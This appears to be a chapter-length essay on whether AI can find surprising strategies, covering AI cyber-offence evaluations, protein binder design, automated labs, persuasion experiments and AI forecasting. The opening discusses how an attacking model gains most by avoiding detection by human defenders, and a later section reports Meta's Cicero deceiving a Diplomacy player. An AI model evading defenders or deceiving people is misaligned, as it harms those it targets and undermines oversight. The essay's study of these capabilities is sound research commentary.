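Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives another partial answer by testing whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, against 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, called Elite, even though GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run.

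AISI staff also spent two weeks using several models to search for security flaws in a test version of AISI's own research platform, which runs in a defended cloud environment. They found a previously unnoticed setup error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The models were working with the platform's engineers, though, and did not have to hide from them.

None of these tests pitted an Astra model working alone against a large network defended by an alert human team. Such a test would have to record how often the team noticed the model, whether the model kept its access after the team responded, and whether it reached its goal before the team shut it out. It should also penalise noisy attempts, since a model that has only practised without penalties may have learned to try everything. In the earlier calculation, reducing the chance of detection after a failed attempt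 from 5% to 1% raises the chance of getting in from 17% to 50%, so an attacker may gain more from avoiding detection than from finding an original strategy.

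## Experimental science: discovery that must wait for the laboratory

Biologists can't reliably test ideas on a computer copy of a living cell the way hackers can test attacks on a copy of a program, because the simulated cell may not behave like the real one. Researchers in experimental science therefore often search in two stages. A program proposes candidates and ranks them with whatever simulator it has, then people or robots make a few and test them in the laboratory, which serves as the evaluator. The hit rate is the share of tested candidates that pass.

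Better priors raise the hit rate, which reduces the laboratory work needed for a discovery. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one good candidate, researchers must test about 3,000 if one in 1,000 is good, but only 11 if one in four is.

### Quantum experiments that looked impossible

Quantum optics, the study of individual particles of light (photons), is unusually close to a closed domain. Physicists can calculate almost exactly what lasers, crystals and mirrors will do to a few photons. But the parts fit together in an enormous number of ways, and people have poor intuition about the results.

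In 2016 Mario Krenn and colleagues at the University of Vienna described MELVIN, a program that connects optical parts at random and calculates the quantum state they would produce. If the state meets the goal, MELVIN removes unnecessary parts and reports the design. It also keeps useful arrangements as building blocks for later searches. Most random arrangements presumably fail, but testing each one takes only a little computing time.

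The goal was usually some form of entanglement, a link between particles that makes their measurements agree in ways that the particles' individual properties can't explain. In 2018 the Vienna group built one of MELVIN's designs, which entangled three photons, each with three possible states instead of the usual two.

Another design seemed to produce entanglement that the available parts could not create, and Krenn at first suspected a bug. His group studied the program's output, worked out how the design worked, and published the explanation in 2017. Dharna and colleagues cite the work as an example of experiments that scientists dismissed as impossible and later validated.

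A simple version uses two crystals in a row, with one laser beam passing through both. Now and then a crystal turns a laser photon into a pair of photons, both polarised horizontally (H). Plates between the crystals rotate the first crystal's pairs to vertical (V), and the two crystals send their pairs along exactly the same paths. When a pair arrives, nothing about its route reveals which crystal it came from, so quantum mechanics combines the two possibilities:

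(|HH⟩ + |VV⟩) / √2

Each photon alone gives a random result, but the two always match. The pair is entangled because there is no information about which crystal emitted it, even though neither crystal emits entangled pairs on its own.

Physicists had overlapped paths like this in a simpler experiment in 1991, so the program had partly rediscovered a neglected idea and put it to a new use. The design still counts as a surprising strategy, because it was correct and an expert thought it couldn't work. The surprise came from the computer search, and anyone who doubted the design could check it on paper before experimenters had to deal with lost photons and imperfect parts.

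### Proteins that stick to a target

Nobody can calculate exactly what a new protein will do. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines which other molecules the protein sticks to. Many drugs work by sticking to a protein in the body and blocking it, so designers often start by looking for a binder, a molecule that attaches to a chosen target.

In November 2026 OpenAI tested whether its general-purpose models could design binders, small proteins that attach to a target protein. *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* ("GPT designs proteins, 35 show a binding signal"; 羅, 2026) describes the main experiment. Researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where a binder should attach. The model wrote programs that designed the binders' shapes. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then supplied the amino acids, and other specialised models selected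 which designs to test. The company Onava made 322 of the designs, and 35 showed signs of binding.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five targets, with 18 hits for the immune protein IL-17A but only one for TrkA. In further tests, GPT-6.2 wrote new amino acid sequences for molecules that already bound their targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) gives some of these results, and 羅 gives the others.

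| What GPT-6.2 designed | Tested | Bound | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shapes for five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
| New sequences for binders of MDM2 | 88 | 75 | 85% |
| New sequences for binders of VEGF-A | 42 | 26 | 62% |
| New sequences for binders of PD-1 | 59 | 8 | 14% |
| New binding loops for small antibodies against IL-4Rα | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| Redesigned fragments of five antibody drugs | 272 | 179 | 66% |

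Apart from PD-1, the redesigns succeeded far more often than the new shapes, probably because they started from something that already worked. The designs that departed furthest from known molecules needed the most laboratory testing for each success.

凤凰网 compares the 10.9% with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a model built specifically for designing proteins. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different targets, but it gives no sign that the general model is better at protein design yet.

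Anthropic divided the work differently and had a higher hit rate. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude ran the specialised design programs itself, choosing where on each target the designs should bind, combining the programs and picking the designs to order. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs for 15 targets, including four of OpenAI's five. Of these designs, 354 (27%) bound their target, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one binder. Anthropic puts the usual hit rate at 10% to 15%.

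Success rates varied widely between targets. None of the 90 designs for a bacterial protein called MBP was a confirmed binder. If each had had the average 27% chance, the probability of 90 failures would have been less than one in a trillion. MBP is smooth and flexible, so a binder has little to attach to. More designs of the same kind would probably have failed too, so the calculation of how many candidates to test applies only when the method can work on the target.

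Results for TNFα, an immune protein that several expert groups had struggled with, were also hard to predict. Claude Opus 4.8 produced binders for it, while the generally stronger Claude Mythos Preview produced none. Anthropic does not know why. Testing only the stronger model would have missed this ability, and such gaps make it harder to anticipate what a family of models can do.

Experts would have given most individual designs a poor chance but expected some in a large batch to work, which is different from rejecting an idea that turns out to be right. The best candidate for a larger surprise is Claude's result on RBX1, a protein for which people had already held a design competition, although this too was a better product of a familiar kind. Mythos Preview's hit rate was 40%, against 3.7% for the competitors, and its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winner among 245 entries.

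Binding is also only a proxy for a useful drug. 羅 notes that researchers still have to test whether OpenAI's molecules stick only to their targets, remain stable, have the intended biological effect and are safe. Laboratories can measure some of these properties early. According to Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena*, Doudna's team designed an enzyme unlike any seen before and showed that it binds and cuts DNA.

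### Whether a discovery is new

A binder designer knows what counts as success before starting. Anthropic's biologists gave Claude the vaguer task of finding something interesting in DNA databases. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) points out that CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, was first noticed as an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA.

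*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how agents searched 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Ordinary software sorts such enzymes by a list of features that people choose in advance, so it misses oddities that aren't on the list. Claude read the DNA around the enzymes directly and noticed that some of them, in large viruses that infect bacteria, sat beside a series of repeated units about 200 letters long.

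An important difference from MELVIN, which could combine only the parts in its toolbox, is that nobody had to tell Claude that repeats of that kind were worth reporting. The researchers did, however, choose the family of enzymes.

Human scientists then did the laboratory work. Yoon and colleagues report that during infection the repeated stretch is highly active and appears as separate RNA units. The experiment confirmed that the pattern is more than an accident in a database, but it didn't show what the pattern does. CRISPR became valuable once people understood its function. The new system's function was still unknown in early October, so researchers can't yet say whether Claude found a useful tool or a curiosity.

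Its novelty is also disputed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that roughly 950 agents took part, and that a Copenhagen biologist said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the biologist, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, had described the pattern in unpublished doctoral work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had also been sharing its research with Claude.

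Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" but did not allege deliberate copying. According to Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic describes its scientists' direction as only "high-level". It also says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

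If Anthropic is right, Claude independently found something that specialists also considered worth years of study, and apparently found it much faster. That would be good evidence for the discovery claim, although the finding would no longer surprise the people who knew the field best. The evidence would be much weaker if hints from the Copenhagen work somehow reached the search, and the laboratory results can't show whether they did.

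Researchers studying Go can compare a move with a database of professional games going back decades, but biologists have no such record of what other laboratories have noticed and not published. Anthropic could release the complete instructions and logs, which would help settle how much people guided the agents. Readers still couldn't tell from them whether an unpublished thesis elsewhere already contained the finding.

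### A laboratory that checked its own work

Automated laboratories speed up the second stage by having robots do the experiments, but the software must then interpret the results too. In November 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues in Berkeley described one such system, the A-Lab. Its robots mixed and heated powders to make compounds that computer calculations predicted would be stable, then measured the products with X-rays. If a recipe failed, software chose another. The team reported that in 17 days the A-Lab made 41 new compounds from a list of 58, or 71%.

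Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the products and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The calculations assumed that each element occupied its own fixed positions in the crystal, but similar elements often share positions at random (disorder), so a supposedly new compound may be a known material with its atoms mixed. The critics also found that the automated X-ray analysis was too unreliable to support many of the claims.

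Ceder replied that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the software had, but that the team's aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. He maintained that it had made the target compounds. His reply reasonably defends the robots, which carried out a long series of syntheses with little help. But the critics have the stronger case on whether the materials were new, because they identified specific alternatives that the analysis had not ruled out.

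In this case neither the simulator nor the evaluator accounted for disorder in the crystals. The calculations proposed ordered crystals, and the analysis compared the X-ray data with those same ordered crystals. Repeating the test wouldn't have helped, because the test itself was flawed. Anthropic had better protection against this kind of mistake because outside companies tested its binders.

### Theories that looked worse at first

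A compound either has a certain structure or it doesn't, even if the first analysis is wrong, but scientists can take far longer to decide whether a new theory is worth having. In his interview with Patel, Terence Tao recalls that Copernicus's system, with the planets moving in circles around the Sun, was simpler than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one but predicted the planets' positions less accurately. A program that scored the two on accuracy would therefore have rejected Copernicus's system in favour of Ptolemy's, which astronomers had spent more than a thousand years adjusting.

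Aristarchus proposed a Sun-centred system in the third century BC. His critics objected that if the Earth moved, the stars should appear to shift over the year, unless they were extremely far away. The reasoning was correct, and the stars are that far away. Astronomers first measured the shift in 1838, about 2,100 years later.

Johannes Kepler made the Sun-centred system more accurate than Ptolemy's by replacing its circular orbits with ellipses. He had first tried to fit the planets' orbits around nested geometric solids, but that theory was off by about 10% against Tycho Brahe's observations, which were ten times more precise than any before them. Years later he found that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Saturn is about 9.54 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its orbital period should be 9.54^1.5, or about 29.5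 Earth years, which matches the observed period.

Patel compares Kepler to a language model set to give unusually varied answers, because he tried strange relationships for 20 years until one matched the data. On this view, AI could make many such discoveries wherever good measurements already exist. Tao replies that AI has made ideas almost effortless to generate, so the hard part is now checking them. Many journals already report very large numbers of AI-written submissions.

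A match with the data isn't always enough, either. Kepler's law rested on six planets. Johann Bode later promoted a different formula for the planets' distances, based on the same six. The formula correctly predicted the distances of Uranus, discovered in 1781, and Ceres, discovered in 1801. But it put the next planet at 38.8 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and Neptune, discovered in 1846, is at about 30. The formula had passed two tests on new data by coincidence, and astronomers didn't find that out until 45 years after the second.

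Some ideas solve nothing at first but prove useful later. Grant Sanderson tells the Dwarkesh Podcast that the line of thought behind Galois's group theory began about 50 years earlier with Joseph-Louis Lagrange. Lagrange noticed that the 24 orderings of the letters in (a + b)(c + d) give only three different values. He saw that this is why solving a fourth-degree equation reduces to solving a third-degree one. A similar method for the fifth degree would need an expression in five letters with only three or four values, and none exists. Lagrange did not prove that the fifth-degree equation was unsolvable, so a judge who rewarded only solved problems would not have rewarded this work.

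Sanderson adds that people accept other theories quickly, and that physicists could feel at once that general relativity was a good one. Tao thinks some ideas take longer because their value depends on what later scientists do with them, and he doubts that developers can train a model to judge this the way they train it on narrower problems.

Patel suggests that ease of checking may have shaped the order of past discoveries. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* 172 years after Newton's *Principia*, although natural selection seems a much simpler idea. Newton could test his equations against the Moon's orbit, while the evidence for evolution had to accumulate. One pair of theories can't establish this pattern, but the pattern resembles Wei's verifier's law for AI.

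### How far the wait can shrink

Those who expect AI to speed up experimental science can point to gains in both stages, since each round takes less time and produces more successes. Anthropic says that a specialist has historically needed weeks or months to design binders for one target. Claude designed binders for a set of targets in 48 hours. Mythos Preview's hit rate rose from 26.7% to 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time in 24-hour sessions.

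The laboratory still needs weeks to make and test the designs, which limits the overall gain. If design and testing each take four weeks, a team can complete between six and seven rounds a year. Cutting design to two days allows about 12 rounds, and eliminating it allows only 13. With two days of design and one week of testing, the team can complete about 40.

Automation is beginning to shorten the tests. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described a laboratory that continuously changes the mixture of chemicals flowing through a tube and measures the product every half second, instead of waiting for each reaction to finish. It collected at least ten times as much data as similar earlier systems. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed a robotic laboratory through more than 36,000 reactions and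 had lowered by 40% the cost of making a protein without living cells. Those reactions took place in only six rounds, so the model had few chances to learn from earlier results. Progress was also easy to measure automatically, because the goal was to lower the cost of a known process.

Analysing the measurements takes time too. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from two standard tests of a chemical's identity and purity. It finished in 23 and 19 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the contract laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's report arrived four days after the first measurement, but its staff spent only about two minutes processing each spectrum from one of the tests. Much of the delay therefore came from samples and reports waiting in queues.

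Better simulators could remove some experiments, as they did for plasma control. In protein design, their results still need checking. OpenAI's latest internal model passed a computer test with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, according to 凤凰网, but nobody has yet tested those designs in a laboratory. In 2025 OpenAI called such computer tests "often of limited value", because it is unclear whether better scores mean more useful proteins.

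That warning came with a laboratory result that is harder to dismiss. OpenAI and Retro Biosciences had used a model to redesign two proteins that help turn ordinary adult cells into stem cells. More than 30% of the new versions of one of them, SOX2, outperformed the natural protein in a first screen. On average, these successful versions differed from the natural protein, which is about 320 amino acids long, by more than 100 amino acids. That many random changes would almost certainly ruin the protein, but the model had learned from many related proteins, so its changes were far from random. Stronger priors evidently don't always confine a search to small changes.

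The later steps have changed less. A company with a good binder still has to turn it into a medicine, test it in animals and then people, and wait to see whether patients improve. Anthropic says that much of the work of speeding up drug development concerns policy and operations rather than scientific ability.

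## Persuasion and forecasting: domains made of people

Unlike a protein, which folds the same way in every test, a person who hears the same sales pitch twice may respond differently the second time. Nobody can write down rules for how people will respond, and researchers can't return a voter to the state she was in before a conversation. But people answer quickly, so researchers can run far more trials in persuasion than in drug development. The best-known argument against large AI surprises in these domains is therefore that people may already be close to the best possible performance.

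### Three limits on human ability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made this argument in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the same work, lists three limits on human ability, with an example of each. In terms of headroom, they probably come to this:

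- Computational limits, as in chess: a player would find better moves with more time to calculate, so a fast machine can pull far ahead.
- Intrinsic limits, as in writing: beyond some standard, no text is much better than the best that people already write, so there is little headroom for anyone.
- Knowledge limits, as in medical research: there may be a lot of headroom, but somebody has to run the trials, and thinking faster doesn't replace them.

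Narayanan argues that "most tasks aren't like chess". He and Kapoor say that speed is the main human weakness in chess and that few real tasks depend on it. When a task does require speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest. They think that in many other tasks chance makes some error unavoidable, and people already perform about as well as chance allows.

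"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The condition about self-interest matters because some earlier tests only asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to a model, or whether they would give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people do willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor say these tests do not necessarily show whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

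*The Power of Intelligence* points out that headroom can be small because a task is easy, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well. Narayanan and Kapoor think elections are hard in this way.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, makes the idea of unavoidable error precise. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. If an event has probability q and the forecaster says f, the average score is

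q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster, who says 70%, has an average Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 60% averages 0.22. Forecasters of quite different skill can therefore have similar scores. But the 70% depends on what the forecaster can know. Suppose a new poll would reveal that the chance is really either 95% or 45%, each equally likely. The best possible average would fall from 0.21 to about 0.15 for forecasters who had the poll.

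### Replies to the argument

Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nobody benefited from a good Brier score. He saw no reason to think evolution had maximized people's forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that human ability comes from tools and training, not only biology. They agree that better polling or training can reduce the unavoidable error. But they claim that forecasting needs only fairly simple computation, so a trained team with simple tools can extract almost all the predictive information in the data.

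How testable the prediction is depends on which tools the people may use. If a team may consult the best AI forecaster, it can always copy the AI's answer, so AI could hardly ever beat the team by much and the prediction would be nearly impossible to disprove. The prediction could fail if the team had only simple tools.

The history of chess gives some reason to doubt people's judgement of how near the limit they are. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. In 1996 he predicted that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won 4–2, then lost the rematch in 1997. He later promoted teams of a human and a computer, but by about 2013 the human partner had become useless. This history shows that a human contribution can be valuable for some years and then disappear. It does not refute Narayanan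 and Kapoor, who accept that a person can hardly do better than defer to a chess program.

Mathematics is harder for them to explain. Mathematicians had 80 years to disprove the unit distance conjecture, so lack of time was not the obvious obstacle. But unlike a proof, an election forecast can't be checked until after the vote.

### Conversations with 77,000 people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

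Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while models told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

Changing people's opinions about a policy may be easier than changing their preference between candidates. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment published in Nature with more than 2,000 Americans. In about six minutes, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that the typical effect was not huge but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

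These results compare AI with no persuasion or with text, so they provide little evidence about whether AI is more persuasive than skilled people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) included human advocates arguing for immigration, and every model tested was more persuasive than they were. But the advocates appeared in videos of 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots held conversations with a median of seven turns, so the format may explain the difference.

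### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave human persuaders a much better chance against the AI. Both used the same chat platform and argued about ten British policy issues. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

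| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers measured the shifts against people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political. A few people could be much more persuasive than the human average, so the researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average.

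A further experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average donation by about 7 pence. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the conversation, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

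The results establish that AI can beat trained people at changing strangers' political opinions in text conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction remains open, because people lose nothing by changing an opinion and very little by giving away part of a £1 bonus. Testing it directly would be unethical, because a model would have to try to talk people into seriously harming themselves.

The practical effect also depends on how many people would talk to such a system without being paid. If one voter in twenty had a conversation like these, average opinion in the electorate would move by about 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points after ten months. A company whose chatbot people already use every day could reach many more voters and talk to them repeatedly.

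### More claims, or a new tactic?

The debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test whether these differences explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues made it write replies of human length at human speed. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

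Slowing the AI down also cut the number of factual claims it made, from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

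The advantage does not seem to come from lying, though. In the 2025 experiments, instructing a model to invent information made it no more persuasive. False claims were more likely a by-product of making many claims. When an updated version of GPT-4o used the facts-and-evidence strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Researchers gave the models this strategy rather than leaving them to discover it. They assigned the models eight methods from the literature on persuasion and found that using facts and evidence worked best. Two methods that psychologists had favoured, appealing to the listener's own moral values and drawing out personal experience, did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. A human coach might also have advised against answering a stranger with 300 words and half a dozen factual claims. If so, long replies resemble the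 poker overbets, a known option that people had undervalued. But nobody asked the experts for predictions beforehand, so it is hard to say how much the results should have surprised them.

People could not copy the strategy well either. The coaching tool showed debaters what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Professional Go players improved after studying AI because they could place a stone as easily as the program, whereas the debaters could not type 294 words in a second. Speed matters in persuasion, at least in text, which weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for treating persuasion differently from chess.

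An argument built around one person's particular weaknesses would be a better candidate for a surprising strategy. The evidence on tailoring is mixed, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4 had a 64.4% success rate against human persuaders when it had personal information. In the much larger 2025 experiments, tailoring added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Those models had information such as a person's age, politics and stated reasons for an opinion. A chatbot that has talked with someone for months has far more, and these experiments did not test what it could do with it.

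### Cicero and the use of silence

In the experiments, the persuader and the listener usually met only once. Diplomacy players negotiate with the same rivals for a whole game, so Meta's Cicero, an AI that plays Diplomacy, is a useful case between a closed game and ordinary life. The game has exact rules, but alliances depend on what players say and whether others believe them.

Cicero, which Meta presented in November 2022, combined a planner with a language model. The planner predicted what each player would do from the board and the conversation so far, and chose Cicero's moves. The language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 earlier games, wrote messages that fitted those moves. Filters removed nonsense and messages likely to damage Cicero's position. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, about twice the 12.4% average of its 82 human opponents.

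The designers tied Cicero's messages to its planned moves because allies need to know what their partner will do. When Cicero planned an attack, an honest message would have warned the victim, so Cicero tended to fall silent. This kept the plan secret without a lie, but it worked less well when Cicero repeated it on the same player, who could learn to treat silence as a warning. A good move in Go, by contrast, stays good after the opponent has seen it.

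Cicero was not always honest. Peter Park and colleagues later described a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on a move against England and then assured England of its support. But in 2024 Wichayaporn Wongkamjon and colleagues studied about two dozen further games and concluded that Cicero consistently outplayed people through strategy and was still limited at deception and persuasion. Its exact simulator of the board therefore probably contributed more to its wins than its model of the players.

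### Practising on simulated people

If a program had accurate simulated people to practise on, it could search for new ways to persuade much as AlphaZero searched for moves. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues took a first step by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

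This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of two open models. A small one that could run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too alike. The method also increased the number of factual claims and made the open models' claims slightly less accurate. So the search mostly found more of what the researchers already knew worked.

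A wider search would help less than a better predictor. Suppose the persuasiveness of possible replies follows a bell curve, and the predictions correlate with the true effects at r. Picking the reply with the highest prediction out of 12 then gains 1.63 × r standard deviations on average, and picking from 1,000 gains 3.24 × r. Writing over 80 times as many replies therefore achieves about as much as doubling r.

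Other researchers have tested whether language models can stand in for people in surveys and experiments:

- In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and did as well on experiments that had not been published.
- Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a model answer survey questions as each person. Its answers matched people's own about 85% as well as the same people matched themselves two weeks later.
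- In 2025 a group that included Olivier Toubia of Columbia University built simulated copies of individuals from their answers to hundreds of questions. Across 19 new studies, the copies' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the answers of the people they imitated.

Simulations of people thus seem to predict average reactions to ordinary messages fairly well and differences between individuals much less well. Current models may do better at both. A search for an unusual tactic could still exploit their errors, as with other learned simulators. Each simulated listener also usually has no memory of earlier exchanges, so the simulation would miss a tactic losing its value with repetition, as Cicero's silence did.

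Practice on real people avoids these errors but brings back the problem of proxies. A developer can measure a change of opinion within minutes, and the 2025 predictor learned from such measurements. But much of the effect disappears within months, so the reply that produces the largest immediate change may not produce the largest lasting one.

### AI against the best forecasters

Forecasting is easier to score than persuasion, because events eventually show who was right. But a test on past events is valid only if the model had no access to the outcomes. *AI Forecasting in 2026* gives the risk of such leaks as a reason to distrust several early claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters. Better tests avoid the problem by using questions about events that have not happened yet.

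Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. In the table, a score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the people did better. The scores come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) and the intervals from *AI Forecasting in 2026*.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
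|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | – |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | – |

The summer 2026 gap is far too small to show that either team was better. The bots fell further behind in early 2025 before they nearly caught up, so anyone who extrapolated the trend in mid-2025 would have been badly wrong. The best individual forecasters are still people, since four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so adding weaker bots did not help.

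The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

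Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little. In earlier trials, teams consistently beat individuals. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the old forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus contest doesn't have the problem of old forecasts, because both sides forecast during the same season.

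Good Judgment also asks whether the AI systems form their own view. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten those prices as of 11 August 2026. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

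A surprising forecast departs from the consensus and turns out to be right more often than the consensus expects. A forecaster can score well by copying the market price without making any surprising forecasts. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on American interest rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on it. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but on a single decision the difference in Brier score between 100% and 92% is less than 0.01.

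Some developers say they already beat the market. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), one founder says his system turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. That would take almost 16 doublings, which is unlikely to be luck if we consider his account alone, but luck is more plausible if thousands of people tried and the winners went to the conference where Alexander met him. Some markets also have few traders, so their prices are easier to beat than those in well-known markets, and a strategy that works there may not work with larger sums.

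A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close. In August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament open to everyone. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the ranking is public.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, since AI has matched trained teams without meaningfully beating them. They would expect this if both were near the limit of what anyone can know. But chess looked similar in 1997, when programs were passing the best human on their way to a much higher level. The next few seasons should help show which explanation is right. If the bots' lead over a fresh human team grows steadily on the same questions, forecasting had more room for improvement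 than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. If the two sides' scores stay close while the models improve at everything else, Narayanan and Kapoor were probably right.

### Forecasts as a simulator

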